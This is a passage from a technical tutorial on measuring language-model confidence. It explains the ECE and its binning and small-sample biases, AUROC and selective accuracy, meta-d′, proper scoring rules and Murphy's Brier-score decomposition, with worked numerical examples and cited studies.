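Kadane also pointed out that, in principle, no finite record settles what the long-run frequency will be. Any measure of calibration on real data is therefore an estimate. The most common is the ECE. Ideally, it would be the average distance between each stated probability and the true frequency of outcome 1 among all cases given that probability. To estimate it, researchers sort the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities, called bins, and compute

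ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|,

where n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of those with outcome 1, and p̄_b is their average stated probability. Squaring the gaps instead gives the reliability term of the Brier score.

Model A's ECE is 0, since its constant 60% equals its accuracy. Model B was right on 90% of the answers it gave 95% and on 30% of those it gave 85%, so its ECE is

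0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.85| = 0.025 + 0.275 = 0.30.

The difference between average confidence and accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, which the ECE doesn't. Model B's average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, a difference of 0.30. This equals its ECE because the model is overconfident at both of the confidence levels it states. When the absolute difference is smaller than the ECE, the model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

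### Choosing the bins

Most studies use ten bins of equal width: 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. With stated confidence, the result can depend on trivial details, because models so often write round numbers that fall exactly on the edge of a bin. Consider a third model, which also answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 100% |
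| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

If the answers at 90% go in the lower bin, with those at 85%, the ECE is 0.05. If they go in the upper bin, with those at 95%, it is 0.07. If each confidence level has its own bin, it is 0.13. The answers at 90% were right more often than stated and the others less often, so the gaps partly cancel when they share a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation as one of two sources of error in the ECE, along with random variation in the outcomes.

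Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because it can only reduce how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. On Dai and Wang's 1,000 general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE rose from 0.115 with 10 bins to 0.145 with 20. With ten bins containing equal numbers of answers, the two models' ECEs were only 0.051 and 0.078. The answers and stated confidences were the same each time. The three confidence scales that Dai and Wang compared, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, ranked in the same order with 10, 15 and 20 bins, so comparisons within one study can hold even though the ECE depends on the binning. Comparing ECEs from different papers is much riskier.

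Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid the nearly empty bins that equal widths produce when most confidence is high. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them for this reason and sets their number by a rule based on sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions. But equal-count bins are less suited to stated confidence, because many answers can share the same value. If 40% of a model's answers have a confidence of 95%, those answers will fill about four of ten bins and be divided among them arbitrarily.

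Another method, ECESweep, chooses the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements. ECESweep keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a fall in accuracy is probably noise. That assumption is sensible for a model whose accuracy rises with its confidence, but otherwise the fall may be real, and stopping there would hide it.

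Models state so few different confidence numbers that each common one can have its own bin, and only the rare ones need merging. Overconfidence at one common number then cannot cancel out underconfidence at another, though the measurements are still noisy.

### Noise in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster usually has a measured ECE above zero. Suppose a forecaster always states 60%, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. Out of 100 answers, exactly 60 will be right only about 8% of the time. The ECE ignores whether the share right is above or below 60%, so these chance differences don't cancel out over repeated tests. The standard deviation of the share right is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, and the average gap between that share and 60% is about 0.8 times as large. The forecaster's expected ECE is therefore about 0.04, even though the true calibration error is zero.

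More bins make this worse because each bin then holds fewer answers. The table gives the approximate expected ECE of this forecaster and of an equally well-calibrated one who spreads the answers evenly over ten confidence levels close to 60%, each with its own bin.

| Answers | One number | Ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

So an ECE of 0.12 on 100 questions may not indicate any miscalibration. The bias also distorts comparisons. A model that states ten different confidence values tends to look worse than one that always states the same value, and a model tested on 100 questions tends to look worse than one tested on 1,000.

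Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated the bias of the squared-gap version of the ECE. With K bins of equal width and n cases, the expected score is about K/(6n) for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 10 bins and 100 cases, this is 0.017, the square of 0.13.

When each number has its own bin, there is a simple correction for the squared gaps. Subtract from each one the part that chance would produce on average, which one can estimate as

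ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1).

For Model B's answers at 95%, the correction reduces the squared gap from 0.0025 to 0.0007, so most of that gap could be noise. For its answers at 85%, the squared gap only falls from 0.303 to 0.298. Model A's corrected squared gap is −0.002, which means its measured gap was smaller than chance alone usually produces.

*V-ECE* (2026) traces the bias to using the same data both to estimate the frequencies and to measure how far the stated numbers are from them. It proposes splitting the data instead. For the ordinary ECE, the first part is used only to judge whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each number, and the second part is used to measure the average gap in that direction. If the first part gives the wrong direction for some number, the gap there counts as negative and lowers the total. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected result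 is zero. The ordinary estimate tends to be too high and the new one too low, so it is informative to compute both.

### Confidence intervals

Intervals are easiest to interpret when calculated separately for each stated confidence. Model B got 45 of its 50 answers at 95% right, and a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for its true accuracy on such answers runs from 79% to 96%. This includes 95%, so these answers alone don't show that the model is overconfident. For its answers at 85%, the interval runs from 19% to 44%, so the model is clearly overconfident there. Model A's interval runs from 50% to 69%, so even with a perfect calibration score on 100 questions, its stated confidence could be nearly ten points too high or too low.

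Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much the ECE as a whole could vary. They draw n cases at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, and recompute the ECE. They repeat this many times and measure the spread of the results. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) resamples its test questions this way. However, the bootstrap adds to the bias in the ECE. Model A has a measured ECE of zero, but its resampled ECEs would average about 0.04.

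Simulation is a better way to test whether a model could be perfectly calibrated. It keeps the model's stated probabilities, generates artificial outcomes that occur with those probabilities, and computes the ECE of each simulated data set. With Model B's probabilities, the simulated ECEs would average about 0.03, so chance can't explain the measured 0.30. With Model A's, they would average 0.04 and exceed 0.10 only about 3% of the time.

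All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the questions come in clusters, such as ten about the same article, the real uncertainty is probably larger. Resampling whole clusters instead of single questions accounts for this.

### Alternatives to bins

Smoothing uses gradual weights instead of bins with sharp edges. To estimate the frequency at 80%, for example, one averages the outcomes of all cases, giving more weight to those with stated probabilities closer to 80%. This avoids having to decide which bin a number on an edge belongs to. One must still choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and weights that fall too slowly hide opposite gaps just as wide bins do. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reports a smoothed estimate alongside bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the method.

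Isotonic regression requires no such choice. It finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as the stated probability rises. When answers at one stated probability are right less often than those at the one below it, the method pools the two groups. In the third model above, 70% of answers were right at a stated probability of 85%, 100% at 90% and 80% at 95%. Isotonic regression pools the last two groups, which have 56 right answers out of 60, and assigns 93% to both. The average distance between the stated probabilities and this curve is 0.077, which lies between the 0.05 and 0.13 that different bins gave. Like ECESweep, isotonic regression treats every fall in accuracy as noise. The curve also follows chance variation in the data, so a perfectly calibrated model will still appear to have some error.

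Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, sorts the cases by stated probability and calculates each case's error (the outcome minus the stated probability). It then multiplies each error by the next one in the list, adds up the products and divides by the number of cases. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The result estimates the squared calibration error without bins and without the upward bias.

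Chatterjee and Barber tested their method on simulated data and on four programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative. It came closer than binning to the best available estimate of the true error. The basic version assumes that no two cases have the same number, which is far from true of stated confidence, but they also give a version that allows ties. When there are only a few distinct numbers, the simple correction to the squared gaps serves much the same purpose.

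No method of measuring calibration error can be accurate for every possible forecaster if the forecasts can take any value in some range. Suppose someone's forecasts of rain are all slightly different and close to 50%, and it rains half the time. The chance of rain may really have been 50% each time, in which case the forecaster is calibrated. Or the exact number may have determined the outcome, so that a forecast of 50.013% always meant rain and one of 50.014% never did. The true squared error would be zero in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. But if no number ever repeats, the data look the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by about 0.125 or more in one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. In practice, people rule out the second case because it is absurd, and smoothing and binning both depend on some such assumption. A model that keeps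 writing 85, 90 and 95 avoids this problem because its numbers repeat.

### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall and badly miscalibrated on the questions that a particular user asks. Suppose that Model A's 100 questions included 50 about history, of which it got 45 right, and 50 about chemistry, of which it got 15 right. Its constant 60% confidence gives an ECE of zero overall, but it is 30 points too low for history and 30 points too high for chemistry, so a chemistry student who relied on it would trust its answers far too much.

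Dawid's rain example has the same weakness, and here too the subgroups must be chosen without regard to whether the answers were right. Subject, language, question length and the stated confidence all meet this condition.

Terranova and colleagues asked models the same 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. Averaged over all models and confidence measures, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. Language was still associated with calibration after the team controlled for accuracy. They needed this control because accuracy was also higher in English, and an overconfident model can look better calibrated by getting more answers right. The averages include token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, so the gap for stated numbers alone may be larger or smaller.

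Unlike overall calibration, calibration within subgroups also requires some discrimination. To be calibrated in both subjects, Model A would have to state 90% for history and 30% for chemistry. Its right answers would then tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Model B's. Its confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. To stay calibrated when the questions are divided further into groups with different accuracies, the model would have to make finer distinctions.

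Small groups have noisier estimates, so they tend to look worse calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always states 60% has an expected ECE of about 0.055 on 50 answers and 0.012 on 1,000. A fair comparison uses groups of equal size, as Terranova's team did, or corrects for the bias. It also helps to choose the groups in advance. If 20 groups are tested at the 5% significance level, about one should fail by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated in all of them.

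### Why ECE is not a proper score

Unlike the Brier score, the ECE can reward a forecaster for stating something other than the probability they believe, because it scores answers in groups rather than one at a time. For example, a forecaster might know that 50 answers each have a 90% chance of being right and another 50 each have a 30% chance. Stating those chances gives an expected ECE of about 0.04, all of it from sampling noise. Stating 60% for every answer gives a slightly better ECE of about 0.03, because the noise in one large group is smaller, even though the forecaster no longer distinguishes between the answers. With unlimited data, both would have an ECE of zero. The expected Brier score is clearly better for the true chances, at 0.15, than for the constant, at 0.24.

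A forecaster can also use dishonest new forecasts to offset past calibration errors. Suppose someone forecast 60% fifty times, the event happened only 20 times, and the next ten events are certain to happen. Honest forecasts of 100% would bring the ECE to 0.17. Forecasts of 60% would bring it to 0.10, because they raise the share of events that happened after a 60% forecast from 40% to 50%. Under the Brier score, each of those ten dishonest forecasts would add 0.16 to the sum of squared errors, while each honest one would add nothing. Dawid mentions forecasters who "cheat" to look better calibrated, and notes that this wouldn't guarantee calibration on other selections of days.

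The problem can appear without deliberate cheating, as GPT-4's constant 100% confidence on school arithmetic showed. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the ECE can be deceptively low in such cases, but reports it anyway because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. Reporting the ECE is reasonable if it appears with a proper score and a measure of whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones.

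## Measuring discrimination

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, compares every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher stated confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average of these scores. The best possible result is 1, and a result below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. For forecasts, each pair consists of an event that happened and one that didn't.

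In the example of two models with the same accuracy, Model A stated 60% every time. All its pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50. Model B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Score per pair | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 45 × 35 = 1,575 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 95% | 95% | 45 × 5 = 225 | ½ | 0.047 |
| 85% | 85% | 15 × 35 = 525 | ½ | 0.109 |
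| 85% | 95% | 15 × 5 = 75 | 0 | 0 |

Its AUROC is 0.8125, of which 0.156 comes from ties.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is another way to compute the same number. Suppose a user accepts only answers with a stated confidence at or above some cutoff. For every cutoff, the curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. A cutoff of 95% accepts 75% of Model B's right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. Straight lines connect this point to the corners where the user accepts nothing or everything, and the area under them is 0.8125. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) identifies this area with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard tool for testing whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

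### Order and ties

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. A model that gave 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that AUROC is therefore not a strictly proper score, meaning that a forecaster can state distorted probabilities without lowering its AUROC, as long as they stay in the right order.

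Merging two confidence levels, however, can change the AUROC. If Model B's 85% and 95% both became 90%, every pair would tie and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. Saturation also creates ties. If a model gives its highest number to 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, 72% of all pairs tie at that number, and the AUROC must lie between 0.54 and 0.56 however well the model orders the rest.

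### Selective accuracy

Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those left when the user drops the least confident. Users can estimate from it how many mistakes they will meet, which they can't do from an AUROC of 0.81. If the user keeps half of the answers, selective accuracy is 90% for Model B and 60% for Model A. If the user keeps 70 of Model B's answers, 20 of them must come from the group tied at 85% confidence. If those 20 are picked at random, about six will be right, which gives 51 right answers out of 70, or 73%.

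Selective accuracy depends on the base rate, while AUROC doesn't. A model that, like Model B, states 95% confidence for three quarters of its right answers and one eighth of its wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.8125 whatever its accuracy. But if it gets 90% of all questions right, 98% of the answers it states with 95% confidence are right, and if it gets only 20% of all questions right, 60% of them are. So no particular AUROC is high enough to make a model useful in general, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* also warns.

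In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured selective accuracy for small open models on trivia questions, using token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy by about 26 points for the base version of Llama 3 8B (from 47.8% to 74.0%), 24 points for the version trained to follow instructions (from 58.4% to 82.8%), and 17 points for Gemma 2 9B (from 62.7% to 80.1%).

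These gains are not quite comparable, because ranking can add less when a model is more accurate. A perfect ranking would have added 48 points for the base Llama but only 37 for Gemma. As a share of the possible gain, the gains were 55%, 59% and 47%. Gemma's is still the smallest, but the order of the two Llamas is reversed.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A model's confidence can discriminate because it is lower on questions that are hard for the model, or because it is lower for wrong answers than for right answers to the same question. AUROC does not separate these two effects. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states those percentages as its confidence. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and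 hard questions its AUROC is 0.95. But if it gives two different answers to one question, its confidence can't be used to choose between them because it is the same for both.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* extends the idea to a full range of difficulty by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has its own chance p of a right answer, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the confidence in each answer is p, regardless of the answer. This confidence had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

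The last figure is easy to derive. Questions with a high p produce more of the right answers, so among right answers p has density 2p, and among wrong answers it has density 2(1 − p). A wrong answer has a value below p with probability 2p − p². The chance that a right answer has the higher number is therefore

∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Confidence of this kind has some practical use, so the paper goes too far in calling it uninformative in practice. Someone who gets one answer per question and keeps only those with confidence above 50% would find 75% of them right, compared with 50% of all the answers. The confidence is useless for picking the best of several answers to the same question.

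The paper proposes a *sensitivity* test to expose such an estimator. The model answers each question ten times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The test takes the average difference in confidence between the largest group and the smallest, subtracts the average difference within the largest group, and ignores the sign of the result. Confidence that depends only on the question scores zero.

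P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a real method that behaves like the simulated one. It uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers. Averaged over 11 models, it had an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 0.00 on questions about obscure facts. On the same questions, stated confidence had a slightly higher sensitivity, 0.07, but a lower AUROC, 0.66. On a set of science questions, stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.64.

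The sensitivity test needs no answer key, but it checks only whether the stated confidence changes, not whether it changes in the right direction. In the simulation, confidence picked partly at random scored 0.18. Saturated confidence values also score low almost automatically, since they have little room to differ.

A more direct test uses an answer key and computes AUROC separately for each question that received both right and wrong answers. Taubenfeld's team ran a similar test on nine open models, with 30 answers to each question, and compared four confidence signals. The models stated two of them, a 0 or 1 and a number from 0 to 100. The other two were the average probability of the tokens in the response and P(True), the probability of the token "1" when the model had to judge its answer with a 0 or 1.

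| Signal | Calibration error after rescaling | Right answer ranked above a wrong one to the same question | Saving in a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column shows how many fewer answers a vote weighted by confidence needed to match the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote. The best calibrated signal saved the fewest answers, while how well each signal ranked answers to the same question predicted the order of the savings. Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula for this ranking gives no credit for ties, which would count against the confidence numbers that the model states. But ties don't help in a vote either, so the disadvantage is partly real.

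Token probabilities also discriminate better between questions than between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using four scores computed from token probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the score ranked questions by the model's success rate better than it ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking of answers to the same question was close to chance with every score. Information about difficulty was already present early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

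The distinction matters more when a model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It got 963 of them right every time and 729 wrong every time, so choosing among the answers could have made a difference on only 15% of the questions. On a separate set of questions from the same source, the share of right answers among the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999. That share can't be used as confidence, because computing it requires an answer key, but the result shows that a score can have an almost perfect AUROC even if it is the same for every answer to a question.

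### Comparing models with different accuracy

AUROC compares a model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its mistakes, so two models that make different mistakes are scored on different sets of right and wrong answers. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that one shouldn't compare such AUROCs between models.

A model's AUROC can fall even when its accuracy rises. Suppose a new version of Model B states the same confidence as before but gets 30 more questions right, all of them among the 35 that Model B got wrong at 85%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But each confidence level now has 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so answers given at 85% are no longer more likely to be wrong than those given at 95%, and the AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.50. If the new version had instead corrected only the five mistakes at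 95%, the AUROC would have risen to 0.88.

Both kinds of change can occur in real models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. To find out why newer models scored higher, Cacioli looked at the questions that the older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence.

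AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with high confidence. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's, so it was not much better at flagging the mistakes that remained. AUROC also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's high-confidence mistakes, but its confidence in the others was 7.9 points lower. Some drop is expected, because mistakes selected for high confidence leave more room for confidence to fall than to rise. Still, the contrast with Gemma suggests that the newer Claude model had become better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence.

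Higher accuracy doesn't consistently raise or lower AUROC. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 484 image classifiers, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that less accurate models don't generally get higher AUROCs. It doesn't show that the AUROCs of any two particular models are comparable, because large effects in opposite directions can also produce a correlation near zero.

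Discrimination is also hard to measure in very accurate models, because they make few mistakes to compare with their correct answers. When Cacioli divided the questions into six subject areas, the typical model made 20 mistakes in each, and the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was typically 0.20 wide. One model's AUROC of 0.82 in the humanities was based on only three wrong answers. The averages over all 33 models were more reliable, and they were highest for applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66).

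Comparing several signals on the same answers avoids most of this trouble, because every signal is then tested on the same set of right and wrong answers. When comparing models, it helps to report accuracy, selective accuracy and the number of mistakes alongside AUROC.

### Confidence as evidence plus a threshold

Psychologists had the same problem when studying people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people chose between two options and rated their confidence. AUROC rose steeply as the task became easier, although there was little reason to think that people's insight into their own mistakes had changed. Signal detection theory explains why and provides a correction.

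Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that the decision-maker boils each sentence down to one number, the evidence, which tends to be higher for positive sentences. For each type of sentence, the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the decision-maker can tell the types apart. The answer is "positive" if the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. From the answers, one can estimate

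d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of positive sentences called positive, F is the share of negative sentences called positive, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

In signal detection theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the decision criterion. Further thresholds on each side of the criterion turn that distance into a rating, such as 1 to 5. A cautious decision-maker sets these thresholds farther out than a bold one does, and so reports high confidence less often on the same evidence. The theory therefore separates the quality of the evidence from how a decision-maker reports confidence in it.

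It also implies a limit on discrimination, because someone with weak evidence about the sentences also has weak evidence about which answers are wrong. The table gives the AUROC of an ideal decision-maker who bases confidence on all the available evidence, assuming equal numbers of each type of sentence and a criterion halfway between the curves.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC with ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
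| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The statistic *meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal decision-maker would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which measures metacognitive efficiency, the share of the available evidence that confidence reflects. A model with 84% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66 has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of about 1, so its M-ratio is about 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information between answering and rating its confidence.

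### What the method finds in language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings captured much, but not all, of the available evidence.

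AUROC mostly followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks, but the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Results can also rank differently on the two measures. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC, because Mistral's task was harder for it.

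The M-ratio is the better measure of how well a model uses the evidence it has. AUROC or selective accuracy is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. Knowing that a poor ranking was the best the model could produce from its evidence doesn't help with that decision.

The main objection is that the method requires a choice between two options. An open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no second type of stimulus, so there is no d′ to divide by. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two types. Cacioli did this with token probabilities in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later abandoned it because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 reflect the shape of the bell curves. The objection also applies to Dai and Wang's meta-d′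 figures wherever their questions had more than two possible answers.

Even for two-choice tasks, the correction is imperfect. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio removed most of the dependence on difficulty but overcorrected slightly, so easier tasks gave somewhat lower ratios. People's M-ratios also varied a lot from day to day, which may matter less for a fixed version of a model. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that the ratio depends on how much speed people give up for accuracy.

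For open questions, Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is 0 for Model A and about 0.30 for Model B. For the four models in the study, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, again with token probabilities. The measure does not assume bell curves, but it ranked the models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions, so its practical value is still unproven.

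The study also shows that scoring errors can distort measures of discrimination. Earlier versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. A check against human judgments then found that the marking program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to find correct answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, the models no longer ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, and on one of the two sets of questions no relationship remained. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used a similar program, which missed about 30% of right answers. The paper's finding that more random sampling raises the AUROC of token probabilities while accuracy falls therefore needs checking with better labels.

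A model's discrimination on one confidence signal is a poor guide to its discrimination on another. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that computed meta-d′ from the model's highest output probability and others that asked the model to assess its own knowledge. In the atlas, Cacioli compared stated confidence with an earlier test in which 20 of the same models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of AUROCs was 0.00. The two tests also used different questions, so the change of signal may not be the only reason, but a model's AUROC clearly depends on the signal and the questions as much as on the model.

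## Splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution

Allan Murphy's 1973 method splits the Brier score exactly into one part for calibration, one for discrimination and one that depends only on the base rate. It uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by stating a probability they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always raises it. The Brier score is strictly proper because stating p when one believes q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty.

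Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between probability and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance and states p then expects a penalty of

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

which is lowest at p = 1, so the best strategy is to state 100%. A rule that only counts forecasts on the wrong side of 50% is proper, but not strictly. Someone who believes 70% expects the same penalty for stating 51% or 99%, and so has no reason to lie but no reason to be honest either.

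The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. For example, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer on school arithmetic and got 93.6% of them right, which gives a Brier score of 0.064. If it had stated 60% every time, its Brier score would have been much worse, at 0.173. The logarithmic score reverses this order, since it would be 0.54 for the constant 60% but is infinite for the constant 100%, because the model gave zero probability to the mistakes it made.

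Yates preferred the Brier score because a single wrong forecast made with certainty makes the average logarithmic score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are. Language models state 100% confidence often enough for this to matter, so researchers who want the logarithmic score usually have to cap stated confidence at a value such as 99%, and the choice of cap affects the result.

### Murphy's identity, step by step

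We group the cases by stated probability. Group b contains n_b of the n cases, all with stated probability p_b, and a share ȳ_b of them have outcome 1. The base rate is ȳ.

Start with a single group. The error on each case is the sum of two parts:

y − p_b = (y − ȳ_b) + (ȳ_b − p_b).

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross product. The cross product averages zero over the group, because the second part is the same for every case and the deviations y − ȳ_b add up to zero. The average of (y − ȳ_b)² is ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b), the variance of a set of zeros and ones. So

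mean squared error in group b = (p_b − ȳ_b)² + ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b).

According to Yates, the meteorologist Sanders published the split in this form in 1963. The first part is zero if the group is calibrated. The second part is zero if all the outcomes in the group are the same and largest if they are evenly mixed.

Murphy divided the second part further. Averaged over all cases, it is

Σ (n_b/n) ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) = ȳ − Σ (n_b/n) ȳ_b²,

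because the group frequencies average to the base rate. The spread of those frequencies around the base rate is

Σ (n_b/n)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² = Σ (n_b/n) ȳ_b² − ȳ².

Combining the two lines turns the average into ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread. The whole score is therefore

Brier score = Σ (n_b/n)(p_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The Brier score equals the *reliability term* minus the *resolution* plus the *uncertainty term*. The reliability term has a confusing name, since a high value means that the stated probabilities are unreliable. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score, and a lower Brier score is better.

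In the example of two models with the same accuracy, Model A states 60% every time and is right 60% of the time, so its reliability term and its resolution are both zero. Model B is right on 90% of the answers it gives 95% and on 30% of those it gives 85%. Its terms are

reliability term = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.30)² = 0.1525,

resolution = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.09.

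| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.1525 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.3025 |
| Model B, with its numbers read as 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Model B's stated confidences are more useful than Model A's, although its Brier score is worse. It scores worse than a constant forecast because its reliability term is larger than its resolution. But a user who knows how often Model B is right at each confidence level can correct its stated confidences, which removes the reliability term, keeps the resolution and lowers the score to 0.15. No such correction can improve Model A's score.

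### The uncertainty term and unfair comparisons

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. It is 0.25 when half of the outcomes are 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the outcomes become more alike. Comparing Brier scores across sets of cases with different base rates can therefore be misleading.

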